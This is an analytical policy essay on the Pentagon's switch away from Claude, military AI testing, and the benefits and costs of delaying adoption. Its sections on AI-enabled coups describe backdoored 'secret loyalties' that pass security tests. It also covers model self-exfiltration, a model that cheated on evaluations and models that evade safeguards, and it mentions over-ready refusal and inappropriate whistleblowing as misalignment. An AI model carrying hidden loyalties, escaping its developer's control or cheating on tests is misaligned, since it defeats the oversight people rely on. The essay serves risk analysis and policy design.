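A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Moving the work that depended on Claude was much harder. According to Air Force Times, Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because it used prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to searching by hand in Excel, while others delayed the switch because they preferred Claude.

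The replacement still went faster than many people expected. The head of one government contractor predicted that certifying a substitute could take 12 to 18 months. In late May, The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) described Maven as still heavily reliant on Claude. But on 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven had switched "months ago". Its switch therefore probably took three to five months. About 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved by 10 September. In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

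Approval had become faster too. AI companies new to the classified networks said joining now took less than three months, down from 18 months or more before the dispute, according to KSL's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. The companies didn't say whether the Pentagon had cut waiting time or checks. A shorter wait would be harmless, but with fewer checks a flaw could get through at the third step.

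The public knows little about how the Pentagon tested the replacements. The Star reports that a trial began in early March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In the trial, 25 "power users" from five military commands around the world tried models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. The aim was to learn which models they preferred and which best supported military operations. An official, who would not share any scores, said the models answered the same questions differently.

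A trial like this can show that a model is useful, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. If each of the 25 users had asked 100 questions, a fault that appeared once in 10,000 answers would have had a 78% chance of never appearing. If 100,000 people then used the model in Maven and each asked ten questions a day, the same fault would appear about 100 times a day. The Pentagon may have run other tests in secret, but it hasn't published any results.

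Officials and contractors describe the change as a success. Michael said that troops using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had reasons to say so, since Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and Palantir sells Maven. Their statements concern speed and convenience more than accuracy. In March, a contractor had told Air Force Times that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

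Changing models also creates a risk. People who used Claude for months learned which of its answers to check. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The problem could recur with every major update. Elbaum writes that frontier models come out every four to six months and that military testing can't keep up, so a system's behaviour may change without anyone noticing.

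Removing Claude everywhere took the Pentagon just over seven months, which gives a rough idea of how long it might need to withdraw a model with a serious flaw. The department would presumably act faster if it thought a model was sabotaging its work, but it would then have to do without the model or rush to replace it. Having more suppliers should make that choice easier, as Michael argued when he called relying on one model a mistake.

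### Could AI help a small group seize power?

A person can also put a flaw into a model on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. Coups now need the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers, who can refuse to take part or warn others. AI systems that did the soldiers' work might not refuse or warn anyone.

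A plot that needs fewer people could be much easier to keep secret. If each person has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot of ten people has about a 90% chance of staying secret, compared with about 1 in 23,000 for a plot of 1,000.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of government or military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its AI systems, so that military robots passed their security tests and later obeyed the plotters. Or a few officials could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and hack computers.

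The secret loyalty would get from the lab to the armed forces in the same way as the invented source, except that somebody would be trying to hide it. Anthropic's experiment with triggers suggests that it could survive ordinary safety tests, although making a model misbehave on cue is far simpler than making it carry out a coup. Slow adoption does protect against this, because the plotters would need the help of people who could refuse until armed forces replace most of their soldiers with machines, which is still a long way off.

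Slow military adoption protects less against a leader who already controls the armed forces. Leaders can waive purchasing rules and order units to adopt new systems, so a leader planning a coup might be able to speed up adoption first. Slow adoption would also do little to stop a group that used a lab's best model for persuasion or hacking before turning to force.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing access to the most capable ones among several institutions, and buying AI for critical systems from independent suppliers. Models could also refuse illegal orders. But a model that refused too readily could fail its own forces in a lawful operation, and CNAS lists inappropriate whistleblowing as a possible form of misalignment. Someone would have to decide when a model may disobey, and a leader planning a coup would want to control that decision.

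The argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems armed forces use today, and nobody has staged such a coup. The plotters themselves would be taking a large risk, because they would have to trust the AI with the takeover when few people were left to supervise it. A misaligned AI might not hand power to them.

### Attacks that need no army

Other dangers from the lab reach the outside world without passing through the armed forces. KSL reported that Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds security flaws in software, alarmed American officials because it could make hackers much more effective. A criminal group could use a model like that against a hospital or a power company, and slow military adoption would not stop it.

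A model might also carry out an attack without a human attacker. In self-exfiltration, a model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and runs there. The developer could then do little to correct it or shut it down. CNAS says self-exfiltration was not a pressing concern as recently as 2025, because models lacked the skill to escape reasonably secure systems, but that models have been improving quickly. The hack of Hugging Face, which Mills attributed to an unreleased model, shows that a lab's model can harm another organisation before its release.

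Such an escape could also happen through the armed forces. CNAS expects national security agencies to be among the first to face the problem, because they are the most likely to use models with advanced hacking abilities. Keeping those models off military networks would prevent an escape through the armed forces, but not one from the lab.

Slow adoption doesn't protect the armed forces from attack either, because attackers may use AI models that the forces haven't yet adopted for defence. Companies used early access to Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers could exploit them. In May it was unclear whether the Pentagon had done the same.

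## When does delay buy safety, and when does it backfire?

Delay can prevent harm or merely postpone it. It can also make things worse, most obviously when a war cuts the delay short and an armed force rushes to catch up.

### Preventing harm and postponing it

Suppose an army plans to field a program that mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in fog. Waiting three years prevents mistaken strikes if testers find the fault in that time and engineers correct it. If the army fields the same program after the wait, the delay only postpones the first strike.

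Postponing harm still helps, because nobody dies in mistaken strikes during those three years, and a better program or a treaty might arrive before the first strike goes wrong. But an army that counts on either arriving in time is relying on luck. To prevent the harm, it has to test the program in conditions close to war, give someone the authority to act on the results, and field the version that passed. The Army's pairing of Apaches with Shadow drones failed at the second step, because units knew about the faults and their leaders did not act.

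Frontier models make the last step difficult. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and stayed fixed, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly. An army that spent three years testing one model would probably field a later one, and the test results might not apply to it.

A force that spent a delay building a test programme would be safer afterwards, even if it never fielded the first model it tested, because it could use the programme on later models. Kane and Chaudhry want independent testers to compare each model with human analysts on classified data. The testers would also try to make the model invent facts or obey instructions hidden in a document, and would measure how carefully operators check its answers when working at wartime speed. They would repeat these tests for every new version.

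Records of early failures would help too. A House subcommittee has proposed a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents across the Pentagon. Brown calls it the first of its kind in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* and says it would include protected disclosures, though other details remain vague. The House Armed Services Committee's draft would also allow regional centres for testing weapons and new technology. The programme and the centres would make a delay more useful, provided Congress passes them and the Pentagon can staff them.

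### Ten years with and without a delay

To illustrate how much a delay might achieve, suppose military use of AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and frontier development has a 2% chance (both numbers are invented). The chance of avoiding both kinds of catastrophe for ten years is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰, or 73.9%, so the chance of at least one is 26.1%.

If armed forces wait three years before fielding AI, they remove three years of military risk but none of the risk from the labs. The total becomes 1 − (0.99⁷ × 0.98¹⁰), or 23.8%. The table adds three variations:

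| Case | Yearly risk from military use | Yearly risk from frontier development | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1% | 2% | 26.1% |
| Three-year delay | 1% from year four | 2% | 23.8% |
| Three-year delay, with the rates swapped | 2% from year four | 1% | 21.5% |
| Three-year delay that ends in a rush | 1.5% from year four | 2% | 26.5% |
| Three-year delay spent on testing that halves the military risk | 0.5% from year four | 2% | 21.1% |

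Without a delay, the total risk is 26.1% whichever danger is larger. The delay therefore lowers it by 2.3 percentage points when most of the risk comes from labs and by 4.6 when most comes from military use.

Delay can backfire if the armed forces then rush to catch up. If they skip tests and their yearly risk rises from 1% to 1.5%, the total risk is 26.5%, which is higher than with no delay. The break-even point is just over 1.4%, so a modest loss of care cancels the benefit of a three-year delay. If testing instead halves the military risk, the benefit is more than twice that of waiting alone.

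Stopping the calculation after ten years also makes the delay look safer than it is, because the delayed force has used AI for only seven of those years. After 13 years, it will have used AI for ten and faced a 9.6% chance of a military catastrophe, the same as a force that used AI for ten years without waiting. Simple delay therefore only postpones the 2.3 points of risk it appears to remove.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, so a catastrophe from a lab makes a military one neither more nor less likely. But one flawed model could cause both. In the extreme case, where every military catastrophe happened alongside one from a lab, the total risk would be 18.3% with or without the delay.

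It also assumes that slow adoption doesn't change how the labs behave. If the delay made American officials nervous enough to push the labs to race harder, a rise in the labs' yearly risk from 2% to 2.3% would cancel the gain.

### When war removes the barriers

Steckler expects a total war with an equal opponent such as China to remove many of the eight barriers to adoption. Political obstacles would be among the first to go, because Congress would stop arguing over individual budget lines. Bureaucracy would also speed up, as it did after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when the United States took only weeks to set up a War Production Board with sweeping power over industry. Military culture would take longer, but defeats would force it to change.

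Other barriers would last. The United States can't quickly replace the Chinese batteries, rare earth minerals and simple chips that its drones need. Training also takes time, even in an emergency. In May 2023 the United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and Ukraine's best pilots soon began training on them. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and during that time it suffered crashes linked to pilot error.

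The barriers that would last in a major war protect mainly against a rapid build-up of autonomous drones. They would do much less to slow targeting and planning software, which needs no new factory and already runs on the Pentagon's networks. The first barriers to fall might therefore be those on the software most likely to hurry commanders into escalation, when escalation would be most dangerous.

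Rushing equipment into service has hurt American forces before. In the Second World War, the United States put the B-29 bomber into production before it had finished testing, and lost more of the aircraft to engine problems than to enemy fire. In Vietnam, the military fielded the M-16 rapidly, which left marines with a rifle highly prone to failure. In the early 2000s, the Army issued soldiers body armour it had not tested.

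These cases show that rushed equipment can be dangerous, but not that an earlier delay caused the rush. A force that had adopted AI long before a war would still want the newest model during it, and might skip testing that model. Early adoption would help if it produced trained operators and a working test programme, but a force can also build these while delaying wide deployment.

Smaller wars may leave the barriers to adoption in place. In Iraq and Afghanistan, troops urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, but the vehicles were delayed for several years, and hundreds of soldiers and marines died as a result.

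Commanders also have a reason not to rush. Steckler argues that none would field equipment that put their own forces at unacceptable risk, so a wartime military would probably choose cheap, simple drones over untested autonomous ones. Commanders have less reason to be cautious with software whose mistakes would harm people outside their own forces.

### Rivals that do not wait

Delay can also backfire if it slows careful countries while careless ones continue. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that military AI has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year in a careful country and a 1.5% chance in a careless one. The chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is then 18.2%. It falls to 17.0% if only the careful country waits three years to adopt military AI, and to 14.4% if only the careless one does. Delay that comes from a country's own concern for safety will tend to produce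 the smaller benefit, because careful countries are the ones most likely to wait.

In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Panter warns that extreme scepticism about AI could hand an advantage to "less scrupulous competitors". Panter's example of overblown concern is the studies in which language models escalated simulated crises. A counter-study found that simple additions to the prompt, such as telling a model to "be cautious" or to consider de-escalation, significantly reduced the escalation. If the fix is that easy, a country that refused to use such models for years would accept all the disadvantages of delay to avoid a problem it could have solved quickly.

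The result is good evidence that the first studies did not measure how a carefully prepared model would behave, but weaker evidence that armed forces can rely on prompt instructions. If a sentence in the prompt can make a model's responses calmer, a staff officer who omits it or words it badly may get the old behaviour back. Armed forces would still need to test the model as their staff would use it.

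Panter offers no data showing that sceptical countries have fallen behind, and Steckler offers none on how fast China adopts AI, so the size of the advantage is a guess.

A rival gains power from military AI only if the systems work. If China filled its army with unreliable AI, it might become weaker, as the US Army did when it reorganised early into Pentomic divisions. A country that waited could then learn from China's mistakes, but waiting would not protect it if the mistake were an accidental attack on that country.

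### Does delay weaken deterrence?

A country deters an attack partly by persuading others that the attack would fail. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the slow purchase of new technology among the problems that the United States must fix to deter its adversaries. The committee also criticizes American forces for being slow to work the lessons of recent wars into their training and doctrine.

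Ukraine's use of drones gives this argument some support. "We only stand thanks to drone pilots," a soldier there told Steckler. If Russia's leaders had known in 2021 how well a smaller army could defend itself with drones, they might have been less willing to invade. Countries with a nuclear-armed ally still need such defences, since that ally may not be willing to use nuclear weapons to protect them from a limited attack.

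The evidence is less clear for AI. People still fly most of the drones that defend Ukraine. The Senate committee's list also includes thin stocks of munitions and a lack of industrial capacity, and a rival might give those more weight than how quickly American headquarters adopt a new model. Steckler judges that the faster American strikes in Iran did not bring strategic success, so speed does not guarantee that an enemy will give in, or be deterred from fighting in the first place.

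Deterrence also depends on reliability. A rival that knows how to fool an army's sensors has little reason to fear them, so fielding AI before it works could weaken deterrence while making the army look stronger on paper than it is. Rapid adoption may also raise the risk of preventive attack, because a rival may find a sudden jump in strength more threatening than a gradual increase. Delay is most likely to weaken deterrence when the technology already works and the country has no other way to do the same job.

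### Officials who do not know the technology

A government that barely uses AI may have few people who understand it, which would matter in an emergency. If a lab told the Pentagon that thieves had copied a model, or that the lab's AI agents were running without permission, officials would have hours to decide whether to believe the lab's account and which systems to disconnect. They would also need to know what the model could do, and the lab might be their only source.

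Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has too few machine-learning engineers, contract officers who can write a suitable agreement for AI services, and operators trained to spot plausible but false model output. It often relies on test results from the companies it is buying from. Its Responsible AI Office began building clearer testing procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office.

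Military personnel policy makes the shortage worse. Steckler writes that officers in the Army's AI scholar programme have had worse chances of promotion than Army officers overall. In 2023 the head of the Army Reserve said a scheme to bring in outside experts as officers was a "disaster". Hegseth has since ordered an end to Pentagon-funded study at many of the country's leading technical universities.

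But the wide use of GenAI.mil has not solved the problem, because someone who uses a chatbot to fill in travel forms learns little about how to recognise a stolen or deceptive model. Britain's AI Security Institute discovered models cheating without relying on military deployment.

Officials can therefore gain experience during a delay if they spend it on tests, exercises and small trials. Panter recommends this kind of preparation, with an in-house team to check companies' claims, gradual deployment and training for senior officials. Congress has taken a similar step in the defence act for 2026, which, according to the Institute for Law & AI, requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on the evaluation and risks of advanced AI, including AGI. The committee can plan for an emergency, but it will need engineers to tell it what is happening.

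### Which barriers are worth keeping?

Some delays give people time to find faults in a system, while others only postpone its use. For over a decade, the Air Force has wanted to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone to pay for one better suited to electronic warfare, but Congress has repeatedly blocked the retirement. The dispute slows the arrival of new technology without helping anyone learn whether the replacement is safe.

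Steckler would remove many delays of this kind. Steckler wants the Pentagon to write contracts that reward performance, buy from small specialised firms, drop failures quickly, and pay and promote drone operators according to their skill. The main exceptions are testing and human oversight, which Steckler would modernise rather than remove. Testers would get more staff, including people who attack autonomous systems as an enemy would, by corrupting their training data or fooling their sensors. Steckler also wants service members to be able to report failing equipment anonymously, which might have ended the Apache and Shadow programme years earlier.

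How much testing a system needs depends on what it can do. An autonomous fighter may need years of testing, and a cheap drone far less. The need for human approval also depends on how a system is used. A system that intercepts missiles heading for a city may save lives by firing without waiting for permission, but a strike that might kill civilians calls for a moral decision by a person. Steckler admits that the line between attack and defence is blurred, and considers clear accountability the most important thing to preserve. The Pentagon's rule requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but leaves much room to argue about what is appropriate.

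Plummer would require an independent red team to try to break any AI before it enters a kill chain. This rule covers targeting software as well as weapons, so it would have applied to Claude's use in Maven. Plummer also wants a safety certification for every AI purchase, which would add tests involving deception, electronic warfare and cyberattacks. Requirements tied to what a system does are also harder to evade than a fixed waiting period, which a company can meet simply by waiting.

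Plummer and Steckler disagree most about reorganisation. Plummer wants the Pentagon to delay it, while Steckler fears that a war would leave no time to redesign doctrine, training and supply. Small experimental units would address much of both concerns. They could work out how to fight with AI and draft doctrine while the rest of the force stayed organised as it is. Plummer supports such experiments, and the Army has begun some. One division has a 13-person unit that builds and tests its own drones.

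Plummer also wants Congress to pay for replacing the Pentagon's old, disconnected computer systems before AI is in wide use there. A cautious military should speed up this kind of adoption. Better databases would make human decisions safer too, as the outdated record of the school in Minab showed.

Good testing may speed up adoption. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators bypass systems they don't trust, so a model that arrives within 30 days but has never passed a convincing test may go unused. They propose making security certification provisional and monitoring models afterwards. Combined with strict capability tests, this could shorten the Pentagon's wait and still find more faults.

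### The Senate bill

Keeping the right barriers inside the armed forces would not make the labs themselves safer. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed using Pentagon contracts to make the labs somewhat safer. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

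The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. Companies would then have to tell the Pentagon about:

- their security practices and who has access to their models' weights and training;
- any theft, sabotage or unauthorised access;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, acted on its own without a prompt or behaved in other worrying ways.

They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that it was material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

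No vote on the bill had been reported by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its best chance of becoming law this year is as part of the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). An undated Fox television segment, *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, describes an insider-threat reporting requirement as bipartisan legislation that Banks worked on within the defence bill. Some of the proposal may therefore become law even if the separate bill does not.

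A related House proposal is much weaker. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Ronny Jackson of Texas offered in June, would have the Pentagon issue guidance on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting suspicious activity, but companies would not have to follow it. The Senate bill's guidance would also be voluntary, but the bill would make reporting compulsory.

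### Could military contracts make labs safer?

A contract can set conditions for a lab's product, such as a test that a model must pass before the Pentagon accepts it, or for the lab itself, such as how it protects its weights and what it has to report.

Product tests could improve safety inside a lab if the lab fixed the underlying model. Suppose the Pentagon rejected any model that invented sources in more than one report in 10,000. A lab might change its training to meet that limit, which would give its own researchers and every customer a more honest model. But the lab might instead add a filter to the military version and leave the original model unchanged, or train the model to do well on that particular test. A test of the finished product also comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use.

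Security conditions on the company should also protect its civilian customers, because a lab can't secure the weights of a model it sells to the Pentagon if thieves can take the same weights from another of its servers. Monitoring for human spies might also catch misbehaving AI, since an agent that copies files without permission leaves traces much like those of a disloyal employee.

Congress is already considering a contract condition on how labs train models. The Office of Senator Warren's *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA* describes a provision that would stop contractors from using the department's information to train commercial products. The provision's purpose has little to do with misalignment, but it shows that a military contract can regulate what happens in a lab as well as what the lab delivers.

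The reporting rules in the Senate bill would be most useful if they covered unreleased models. Officials might then learn about a dangerous model before the public did, and long before a military unit used it. But the rules would also discourage labs from looking for worrying behaviour, because a lab that doesn't look has nothing to report. A company could also delay its report, because the seven-day limit starts only when the company discovers that a problem is material. Regular outside inspections would reduce both problems, but the Pentagon would need people able to carry them out.

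A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June ordered an end to contracts with companies that limit what the department can do with their technology. Kane and Chaudhry warn that this rewards suppliers with fewer constraints while the department can't verify what any of them deliver. The memorandum also calls for reliable and controllable AI, but it assigns no office to check for this and provides no money for the work. The government could demand both freedom to use a model and strict safety inside the lab, but so far it has pushed much harder for freedom of use.

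A lab could also refuse the terms and give up the contract. Anthropic kept growing after it lost the Pentagon as a customer, so a leading lab might accept that loss to avoid expensive inspections. The terms have more influence on a lab that wants the government's goodwill, and applying the same rule to all suppliers would at least stop one from winning a contract by offering weaker security than another.

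Slow adoption weakens this leverage. A military that buys little AI will have fewer contracts above the $100 million threshold and less to withhold from a careless lab. It could partly avoid this problem by signing contracts early, with strict conditions on the lab, while limiting where its own units use the models.

A small improvement inside the labs could reduce risk as much as a long military delay. In the example where labs are the larger danger, cutting their yearly risk from 2% to 1.7% would lower the ten-year total from 26.1% to 23.8%, as would keeping AI out of the armed forces for three years. Nobody knows whether contract conditions could achieve this. Unlike the protection from a delay, however, the improvement would continue after the armed forces began using the models.
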